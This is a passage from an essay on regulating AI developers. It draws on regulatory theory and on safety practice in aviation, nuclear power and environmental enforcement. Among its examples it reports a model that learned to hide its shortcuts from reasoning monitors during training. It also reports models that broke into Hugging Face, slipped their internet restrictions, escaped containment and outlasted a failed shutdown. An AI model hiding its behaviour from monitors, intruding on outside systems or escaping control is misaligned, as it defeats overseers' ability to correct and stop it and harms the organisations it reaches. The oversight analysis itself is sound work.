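Hume didn't expect the people enforcing the rules to be selfless either. On Farrant and Paganelli's reading, he wanted to use some people's self-interest to restrain other people's. The House of Commons could have seized all the power in Britain, but the Crown could offer individual members favours for voting against the House's collective interest, and enough of them accepted to prevent this. Some of the most promising tools for overseeing a self-interested developer similarly give someone else a selfish reason to watch it.

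Liability gives that reason to victims and their lawyers. Under a negligence rule, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the evidence is on the developer's computers and nobody agrees on what reasonable care means for a new kind of model. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm its system causes however careful it was. The developer then has to decide which precautions are worth taking, which suits an overseer who knows less than the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe new lawsuits that test existing law by suing AI companies over loss of control of their systems. But a lawsuit requires an identifiable victim and a company that can pay.

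Compulsory insurance deals with part of the problem of payment. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it wants to know how the developer tests and guards its models, and it can charge a careless or dishonest customer more. The developer then pays for some of its risk every year, rather than only after an accident. The United States has used a version of this for nuclear plants since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must carry private insurance, and after a large accident they must all pay into a shared pool, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. The law also caps their total liability, because nobody would sell unlimited cover. Insurers of frontier AI would also fear enormous claims, and they would have almost no record of past accidents on which to base premiums.

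Rewards for whistleblowers are the closest thing to the favours that Hume's members of parliament got. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. On a $400 million fine, that is at least $40 million. Such rewards raise *p* where outsiders can't see, and a plan to hide an incident becomes riskier with every employee who has to know about it. Protection matters too. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company, a practice OpenAI then dropped. Even without such a clause, shares can keep people quiet, because an employee whose savings are mostly company stock loses money when bad news gets out.

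Surprise inspections also raise *p*. A company can tidy its logs before a scheduled visit, but keeping them tidy all the time would mean doing much of what the rule requires. An inspector at an AI company might pick a week at random and ask for every alert from the systems that monitor the company's own agents.

Tying fines to revenue keeps them from becoming trivial as companies grow. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $2 billion. If the chance of detection is one in five, a fine of that size deters violations that would gain the developer up to $400 million. A laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers has no revenue, so such a law also needs a fixed sum that applies when it is larger than the percentage, as the European law does.

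Even a huge corporate fine falls mainly on shareholders, many of whom had nothing to do with the breach. Personal responsibility shifts the penalty to whoever made the decision. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, with prison as a possible penalty for knowingly certifying false ones. An AI law could make a named executive sign each safety report. The signatory would bear the disgrace alone, rather than Hume's 1/*n* share of it, but would also have a strong reason to avoid hearing about problems.

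### The campaign against Anthropic's safety reputation

The best-known recent argument for distrusting an AI developer was aimed at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution. On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

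Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. That breadth is impressive, although some signatories run AI companies and stand to gain if Anthropic is embarrassed. Constantin also describes the Center's more specific charges that Anthropic pitches self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

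The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of the danger of a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That differs from calling Anthropic greedy, because such a company could be full of sincere people and still do what a self-interested company would do. An overseer who tried to judge its sincerity would be reassured. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, makes a related complaint in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Leaders of AI companies say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares isn't sure whether that is moral, but argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic doesn't.

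Other critics are less worried about superintelligence. When Anthropic changed its safety framework, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. In her view, it had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

Anthropic had already answered a similar accusation in September, after Coxon's resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, which it said sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's record compared with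 its rivals', and the Future of Life Institute's grades support it. It does little to answer the complaint about the pause pledge, because Anthropic had rewritten the framework it cited.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft federal bill, which had leaked in October. He said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for. He thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

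Outsiders could argue about Anthropic's motives for years. A legislator who follows Hume's maxim can write the law without waiting for them to agree.

### The reward for not looking

The main weakness of this whole approach is that a company can only get punished for what somebody finds, and the company itself is usually best placed to find it. Imagine a developer that could search a year of old logs for an incident it should have reported. The search costs $1 million and has an even chance of turning up one incident, which carries a fine of $40 million. If the developer doesn't search, the overseer might still find the incident. These are the developer's expected costs:

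| | Overseer finds 1 incident in 10 | Overseer finds 1 incident in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't search | $2m | $5m |
| Search and report, full fine | $21m | $21m |
| Search and report, 90% off the fine | $3m | $3m |
| Search and report, no fine | $1m | $1m |

With the full fine, a developer that cares only about money will not search its logs. A bigger fine makes this worse, since doubling it adds $20 million to the cost of searching honestly but only $2 million or $5 million to the cost of not searching. The developer has the same incentive to avoid safety tests that might reveal a reason to delay a launch. Lawmakers can require tests and record-keeping and punish companies that skip them, but a company can still run a required test half-heartedly.

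The usual remedy is to cut the penalty for companies that promptly report themselves. The table suggests that this works only if the overseer is likely enough to find incidents on its own. A 90 per cent discount is enough when the overseer finds one incident in four, but not when it finds one in ten.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tested this idea on a large scale since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that discovers a violation through systematic self-checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

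In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these companies less, and the improvement suggests that the companies deserved the lighter scrutiny. However, companies chose whether to take part, so some of the improvement may reflect which companies chose to report themselves.

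*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a study of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, only partly supports a pure theory of self-interest. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, as deterrence theory predicts. But they were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records, which an overseer most wants to reach, were much less likely to follow through.

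*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy were relatively minor compared with those the agency found itself, and often concerned reporting and record-keeping. Reducing penalties for self-disclosure could similarly lead AI developers to report late paperwork but not serious incidents.

AI overseers would start from a weaker position than the agency did. The agency's inspectors could visit a factory and draw on decades of experience with similar plants. Few officials have comparable experience with a frontier developer's internal systems, so a company might reasonably guess that its chance of getting caught is closer to one in ten than one in four. At those odds, the overseer would have to waive nearly the whole fine to get the company to search honestly for its own violations, and the offer would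 still work only for companies that know how to search their own systems.

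## The case for presuming carelessness

An overseer who presumes carelessness expects most serious failures to come from error, haste and poor coordination, which trust and threats do little to fix. Some companies, for example, couldn't search their own systems properly even if an overseer waived every fine. She therefore cares more about whether a developer can do what it promises than whether it is sincere. If it can't, she requires it to learn how or stops it from trying.

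The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this kind of failure in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA launched it in January 1986, the morning after engineers had warned that cold might stiffen the rubber seals in its boosters, and seven people died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan reported that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, though many people had assumed that they knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule, as amoral calculators in Kagan and Scholz's sense would. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and each time engineers and managers had studied the damage and judged it acceptable, until damage that would once have alarmed them looked normal.

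The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 had a similar history. A valve stuck open, a misleading light suggested that it had closed, and the operators cut back the cooling water because they thought the reactor had too much. Part of the core melted. A valve had stuck open in the same way eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island, even though nobody gained from their not being told.

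Two famous disasters can't show how common such failures are. Safety researchers often attribute 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents to human error, but that label can include mistakes that result partly from someone's deliberate choice. If managers cut the number of crews to save money and a tired pilot then makes a mistake, investigators may record it as human error.

### Why fines and good intentions don't supply skill

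Suppose two teams at a developer each think the other reports incidents, so the company has a 2 per cent chance each month of missing one. If the fine is $40 million, this confusion costs the company up to $800,000 a month in expected penalties, and a rational company would pay to clear it up. But nobody there knows about the confusion, so nobody calculates what it costs. The company is fined only after the missed incident has revealed the problem.

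The threat of fines can make executives look for such problems and hire people who know how to find them, but it works best for companies that can already tell good advice from bad. The busy plant managers in Scholz's research seem to have needed an inspector to point out the hazard more than a bigger fine.

Wanting to be safe doesn't make people good at it either. In October 1935 an experienced army test pilot took off from an Ohio airfield in Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber. The crew's own lives were at stake, but they had forgotten to release a lock that held the control surfaces still on the ground. The plane climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two of the crew. Army pilots responded by writing a checklist.

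### Tools that don't depend on motive

Minimum technical standards require every developer to take basic precautions, such as keeping complete logs or getting a second person's approval before changing how a model is trained. A weak company then doesn't have to discover these precautions for itself, and an inspector can check for them without judging anyone's character.

Licensing keeps people from starting dangerous work before they are competent to do it. American nuclear operators must pass examinations to run a particular plant, and then keep retraining and retesting. An AI overseer could similarly require developers to demonstrate that they can halt a training run before allowing them to start a larger one.

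An overseer could also require a developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring documents of this kind before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The overseer would need staff who can find flaws in plausible arguments.

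Checklists help people remember steps they already know. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent at eight hospitals that introduced a surgical checklist. Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly on whether they used one. Hospitals reported almost universal use, but David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that neither deaths nor complications had fallen significantly at the 101 they studied. An overseer can't make people pay attention by ordering them to tick boxes. Drills are harder to fake, because an inspector can time how long a company takes to stop a model.

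Independent safety layers limit the damage from any single mistake. Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in 20. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 8,000. But if the same team sets up all three, and has one chance in 200 of making a mistake that disables them all, the chance that all three fail rises to about one in 195. So the overseer should ask who maintains each layer, as well as how many there are.

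Fail-safe defaults make a system stop in a safe state when something breaks. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. An overseer could apply the same idea to incident reports by making every developer send a weekly message, even when it has nothing to report. If the message didn't come, an official would phone the developer. That would have uncovered the departed employee's inbox within a week or so.

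### How aviation gets people to admit mistakes

None of these tools helps with a hazard that nobody has reported to the overseer. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

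The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over the collection of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
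2. NASA's analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions.
3. They remove names and other identifying details, and send the reporter a dated receipt.
4. They add the report to a public database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will waive the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days and has no other violation on record from the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct showing that the pilot isn't competent or qualified. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

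The exclusion for incompetence matters because without it, people could keep making the same honest mistakes and keep receiving leniency. A pilot who can't fly safely may have to retake the test, even after reporting a mistake honestly.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will report their own mistakes under the right terms. The total doesn't show how many crashes the reports have prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how common a hazard is.

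In 2015 the FAA extended similar thinking to its dealings with airlines, repair shops and pilots. Its officials had often responded to violations with formal enforcement. Under what the agency now calls its Compliance Program, inspectors first ask why a violation happened. If the cause is a flawed procedure, a simple mistake, a misunderstanding or rusty skills, the inspector and the offender agree on a remedy, such as retraining or a rewritten manual. The FAA reserves enforcement for reckless or intentional violations, and for people who can't or won't fix the problem. The programme is popular, but the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether it improved safety.

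NASA's reporting system would be hard to copy for AI because reporters would be easier to identify. Many thousands of pilots fly the same few types of aircraft, so an unnamed report could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one detail about an incident might identify the company and the team. The overseer would have to publish less, publish later, or protect reporters so well that it wouldn't matter if colleagues guessed who they were.

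### Just culture

Safety specialists call the principle behind these schemes "just culture". The psychologist James Reason described it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) as an atmosphere in which people feel safe to report problems but also know where acceptable conduct ends. Reason rejected blanket amnesty, because staff who see colleagues get away with recklessness stop believing that the system is fair. The engineer and lawyer David Marx later sorted conduct into kinds that call for different responses:

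| Conduct | Example at an AI company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An engineer enters the wrong setting for a training run | Support the engineer and make the setting harder to get wrong |
| At-risk behaviour | A team has stopped getting a second approval because it slows everyone down | Coach the team and make approval quicker |
| Reckless behaviour | A manager who understands the danger turns off monitoring to meet a launch date | Punish the manager |

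One way to sort a case is to ask whether someone with similar training in the same position might well have done the same thing. If so, replacing the person will not help much, because the next one will probably make the same mistake. This test works badly for the gradual slide that Vaughan described at NASA, because once everyone has accepted a dangerous habit, any colleague would have done the same.

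Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who writes about safety, points out that somebody has to decide which conduct is reckless, and that this person's position affects the decision. Executives will tend to blame an engineer's slip more than the deadline they set. An overseer of AI developers would therefore need to look at the deadline too.

### Nuclear plants inspect each other

The owners of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could end the industry, a fear reflected in the title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

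INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know from their own jobs what a well-run control room looks like. They watch operators work and look for bad habits as well as faulty equipment. INPO then scores the plant. It keeps the scores from the public, but Rees describes private meetings at which the industry's chief executives saw one another's results, so the people whose opinion mattered most to an executive knew if his plant had scored badly.

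Besides embarrassment, the companies faced financial and regulatory pressure. Their shared insurer took INPO's assessments into account, so a bad plant could cost its owner money, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that the commission's power mattered a great deal. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had done little. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

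Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

Frontier developers share the fear that one company's catastrophe could lead to strict regulation of them all. But most American power companies in the 1980s had local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another plant usually didn't work for a competitor. Engineers from Google inspecting OpenAI would see secrets worth billions, and the companies already face an antitrust suit over much looser cooperation. A similar inspection program for AI might need inspectors who had left the industry, or government staff who had worked in it.

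### Mistakes at Google and OpenAI

A company can accidentally break a rule it believes in, as Google did while training a model. Developers often read a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a task, to see whether it is misbehaving. Google avoids penalising a model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to leave the evidence out. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in one training run, the company mistakenly let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

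Google had nothing to gain from this mistake. The company already had the right intention, so a large fine would hardly have prevented it. A second person might have caught it by checking what each penalty applied to before the run began. The result is also a warning for overseers, because staff who expect to be punished for whatever they write down may similarly keep making mistakes but stop recording them.

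OpenAI's failures in 2026 had larger consequences. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some of its research and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. In August it extended monitoring to all such training and evaluation for models above a certain capability. It also wrote a rule that staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false.

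On 20 September a model in training got past the restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half more hours before someone stopped it by hand. If August's rule covered this alert, staff should have stopped the run within about half an hour. OpenAI had written down roughly the right procedure, but five weeks later neither the automatic system nor the staff carried it out in time. A realistic drill might have found the fault beforehand.

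OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The pause ended on 1 October, and the company described a broader set of repairs on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the main ones:

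- **Containment.** OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind several barriers, and has its strongest models keep testing those barriers. It also added two independent blocks where the September failure happened.
- **Halting.** A central system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher who wrote a particular program forgot to include a way to stop it.
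- **Release.** A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before employees can use the model in their ordinary work, and again before the public can.
- **Disclosure.** Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and an internal safety group decides if people disagree.

Nearly every tool in the carelessness approach appears here. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the halting system, adds that models stop producing output if the system goes down, just as the train stops when its hose bursts. These repairs are much more useful than a promise to be more careful because they still work when somebody forgets.

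OpenAI's repairs don't prove that companies improve without threats. By September the company faced a Senate investigation, and lawmakers were pressing for compulsory kill switches (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI also supplied the description of the repairs. It expects to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

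eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta had also reached real organisations during evaluations. If the Future of Life Institute's top-graded company and one with a D+ both lose control of their tests, the most likely explanation is that nobody in the industry is very good at controlling them yet, although the companies were also all in a hurry.

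### Pleading error, and choosing it

The worry is that self-interested developers will call everything a mistake. Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the early warning about the valve, later provided an example. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the federal regulator had caught. It looked like a maintenance failure, and it was, but the owner had also persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection. In 2006 the owner paid $28 million under an agreement acknowledging that employees had knowingly given the regulator false information.

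Defenders can answer that aviation never offered leniency for everything. A developer could lose its protection if it reported late, lied, or failed to make the repair it had agreed to. Protection could also cover the employees who report a mistake but not the company that profited from it. These limits are sensible, but the temptation to break the rules is much greater in AI than in aviation. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude usually gains nothing and shares the risk of a crash, whereas a developer that skips a test and claims to have forgotten it may gain months on its rivals.

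Detailed standards can also preserve bad practice. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticised the industry and its regulator for having come to treat meeting regulations as the same thing as being safe. AI practice changes much faster than reactors do. A law that copied OpenAI's monitoring rules in early August would have been out of date by the end of the month.

Overseers can reduce this problem by specifying what a safeguard has to achieve. A rule might require a developer to be able to stop any of its frontier models within a minute, and to prove it in unannounced drills, but let the developer choose the software. Regulators could also give each standard an expiry date, so that somebody has to reconsider it. Rules based on outcomes are harder to inspect, because inspectors have to judge whether a company's own invention works instead of checking that it has installed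 a certain device. The weakest companies, which presuming carelessness is most meant to help, may also prefer to be told exactly what to do.

The strongest objection is that companies can choose to be careless. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would cost about 20 per cent as much as the computing it monitors. At that rate, a company that spends $2 billion a year on that computing would pay $400 million a year for monitoring. If executives refuse to pay and an accident happens, they can honestly say that they didn't intend it. They may not know how large the risk was, because finding out would also have cost money. Companies also choose launch dates, which cause much of the haste that leads engineers to make mistakes.

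An overseer who presumes carelessness still needs some penalties. She can leave an engineer's slip unpunished but fine a company that has too few safety staff, skips its drills or leaves models unmonitored. Executives weigh those decisions against a budget, and a penalty larger than the saving can change what they decide. FAA inspectors do much the same when they help an airline find the cause of a violation but begin enforcement if it won't pay for the repair.

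## Starting with persuasion and escalating when it fails

FAA inspectors usually talk to an airline first and turn to penalties only if talking fails. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite turned this approach into a general theory. They argued that a regulator should start by assuming that a company will cooperate, rather than deciding beforehand whether it is honest, greedy or incompetent. She should watch what it does, get tougher in steps if it doesn't cooperate, and ease off once it starts to comply. She keeps the severe penalties in reserve but makes sure that every company knows about them.

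John Braithwaite spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors at work, and found that the people he met rarely had a single motive. One nursing-home administrator cried when inspectors criticised her home, and told them how much she cared about her patients. Braithwaite then watched her for three days and concluded that she did care, but that she also enjoyed power and paid attention to money. Regulators will lose the goodwill of someone like her if they treat her as a crook, but if they trust her completely, they will regret it when she puts money first.

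Persuasion also saves inspectors the time they would spend in court if they prosecuted everybody. People also tell friendly inspectors more. Braithwaite often saw coal mine safety directors take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and show him where to find the paperwork. The directors needed the inspector's threat to win an argument inside their own companies. A safety lead at an AI company who wants two more months of testing might use an inspector in the same way.

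Trying persuasion first also matters for fairness. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) explains that people are more likely to see a penalty as legitimate if the regulator tried dialogue first, so the penalty does less to weaken their sense that they ought to obey.

### Climbing the pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the base. Above it come a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. The size of each layer shows how often the regulator uses it, so most cases should end near the bottom. The steps differ between industries. For a frontier developer that reported a serious incident on day forty, when the law allowed fifteen, they might look like this:

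| Step | What the overseer does | What moves the company up |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains what counts as an incident and asks why the report was late | Another late report, or a false explanation |
| Warning and repair plan | Agrees a written plan with a deadline, and offers help from people who have run reporting systems | The company misses the deadline |
| Closer inspection | Sends an outside auditor into the logs every week at the company's expense | The auditor finds incidents that the company hid or overlooked |
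| Fine | Takes back what the company gained from the delay and adds a penalty | The company pays but doesn't change |
| Suspension | Stops the next release, or the training run behind it, until the company passes an unannounced drill | The company evades the order or keeps failing the drill |
| Loss of licence | Ends the company's permission to train frontier models | This is the last step |

Deadlines are important because companies can gain by stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a 1985 model by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin in which companies delay complying, even when complying would be worth the cost, because they expect to negotiate a cheaper deal later. An AI company can gain even more by stalling if it releases a model while the talks continue. Escalation removes that advantage only if the overseer escalates on time.

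The overseer can save effort on the middle steps by getting the company to help punish itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies including Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers to report publicly on the companies' misconduct. Companies agree to this when the next step would be worse for them.

Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, explains why giving a regulator only one drastic power tends to fail. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, it can't respond to ordinary offences, and the stations know it. With several milder penalties as well, it can answer each offence in proportion and hold the drastic one in reserve. Braithwaite suspected that a taller pyramid would keep more cases at the bottom.

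He got this idea from a study of 96 Australian regulators, which identified a group of agencies that had enormous powers but almost never used them. One was the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, whose method a lawyer for a consumer group described as "regulation by raised eyebrows". But the study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its powers may have frightened companies into good behaviour or become too friendly with them.

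Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. Government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, each company must write its own rules, which officials approve and then enforce. If that fails too, government writes the rules, at first with discretion over punishment and eventually without it. Laws that make AI developers publish safety frameworks resemble the second stage, except that Ayres and Braithwaite would require officials to approve each framework. The European Union's AI Act contains parts of a pyramid for individual companies. Officials may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before they demand information or changes, and can ultimately restrict or withdraw a model.

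### The game behind the pyramid

The case for escalation doesn't depend on companies having a conscience. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming that companies care only about their costs. In his example, an agency wants a factory to emit less sulphur. The factory can look for an efficient way to cut pollution, or it can evade. The agency can be flexible about technicalities, or it can enforce every rule to the letter. The results for one year are:

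| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | Company pays $2m, agency removes 100 tons | Company pays $4m, agency removes 125 tons |
| **Company evades** | Company pays $1m, agency removes 50 tons | Company pays $3m, agency removes 75 tons |

The company saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the company does. If they deal with each other only once, they will therefore end up in the bottom right-hand corner, although both would prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

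If the agency and the company expect to meet again, the agency can make its flexibility depend on the company's behaviour. Under a strategy called tit for tat, the agency starts out flexible and then copies the company's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found that this simple rule did very well against more sophisticated ones in computer tournaments. Scholz argued that it could keep a selfish company cooperating if the company cares enough about future dealings to give up a quick gain.

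A simpler example shows how much the company must value future rounds in order to cooperate. Suppose that in each round it gets 5 points for evading a trusting regulator, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both are hostile, and that after a single evasion the regulator never trusts it again. By evading, the company gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. If it values each round half as much as the one before, those later losses are worth 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to 2, so it breaks even. It will therefore cooperate if it values the next round at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 times as much as this one.

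That value reflects doubt about the future as well as impatience. A start-up that may be bankrupt next year, or a company that expects the race to be over by then, has little reason to protect its relationship with a regulator.

Suppose a race raises the prize for evading from 5 points to 10. Evading now gains the company 7 extra points immediately, but still loses it only 2 points in each later round. The company will cooperate only if it values the next round at least (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9 (about 78 per cent) as much as the current one. A company that values the next round at 70 per cent of the current one would have cooperated before the race but will evade during it, even if its leaders are no greedier than before.

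Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to let companies regain trust, because a company that can't has no reason to reform. But in a race, forgiveness can make repeated evasion worthwhile. Suppose the company gets 0 points when it complies while the regulator is still punishing it, and the regulator forgives it after one such round. The company can evade for 10 points, accept its punishment for 0, and then evade again. It averages 5 points a round, while an honest company gets 3, so evasion is the better choice however much the company values future rounds. With the original prize of 5 points, it would have averaged only 2.5. An overseer of AI companies should therefore make sure that a company has lost whatever it gained by evading, including any lead over its rivals, before forgiving it.

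Prosecutors have often gone easier on American drug companies that sign agreements to improve their internal controls. In his chapter of *Regulatory Theory* (Drahos, 2017), Braithwaite calls the results disappointing and notes that Pfizer has had one failed agreement after another.

### Pettit's screens

The pyramid begins when a regulator meets a company, but the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed starting earlier, when institutions are designed. In "Institutional Design and Rational Choice" (1996), he objected to designing institutions around the worst people in them. On his account, most people do their jobs without constantly asking what they will gain, and self-interest takes over only when the job goes too far against their interests. Treating them all as self-interested from the start may lead them to think more about their own gain.

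Pettit's designer therefore starts with screening, which means choosing who gets power and which options they have. Courts screen jurors when they exclude the defendant's relatives. The designer then adds mild sanctions that a decent person wouldn't find insulting, such as exposure to other people's good or bad opinion. Heavier penalties are only for those who still misbehave.

An AI overseer could screen people by requiring that a developer's head of safety have relevant experience and no bonus that depends on launch dates. She could also change the options available, for example by giving engineers a confidential way to contact her and prohibiting any arrangement that lets one executive switch off monitoring alone. These measures don't have to wait for a violation, so they are better suited than the pyramid to preventing irreversible harm. Screening for competence would also help with careless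 developers.

Screening works less well on companies than on people. A court can call another juror, but an overseer can't replace a frontier developer with a better one, because there are only a handful. She could refuse a licence to an unprepared newcomer, but excluding a developer that already has millions of customers would be much harder. Pettit also left the last stage vague, so the overseer would still need something like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid to decide how to escalate.

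### When a company can't do what it is told

The original pyramid handles carelessness badly. Suppose the developer with the late report doesn't know how to search its own logs. It fails to follow the advice and then misses the deadline in the repair plan. The overseer may take both for defiance and move on to fines, which make the company more willing to comply but no more able to. Ayres and Braithwaite addressed this in 1992 by suggesting that a regulator could persuade incompetent managers to accept help from consultants.

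Braithwaite later gave incompetence a bigger place in the theory. The pyramid in his 2017 chapter has three layers, based on his advice to negotiate with virtuous companies, deter rational ones and incapacitate incompetent or irrational ones. At the bottom, negotiation takes the form of restorative justice, in which the people responsible for a harm discuss it with those affected and agree how to put it right. At the top, a nuclear plant manager who doesn't understand the engineering has to leave the job, and if the whole management isn't good enough, the company loses its licence.

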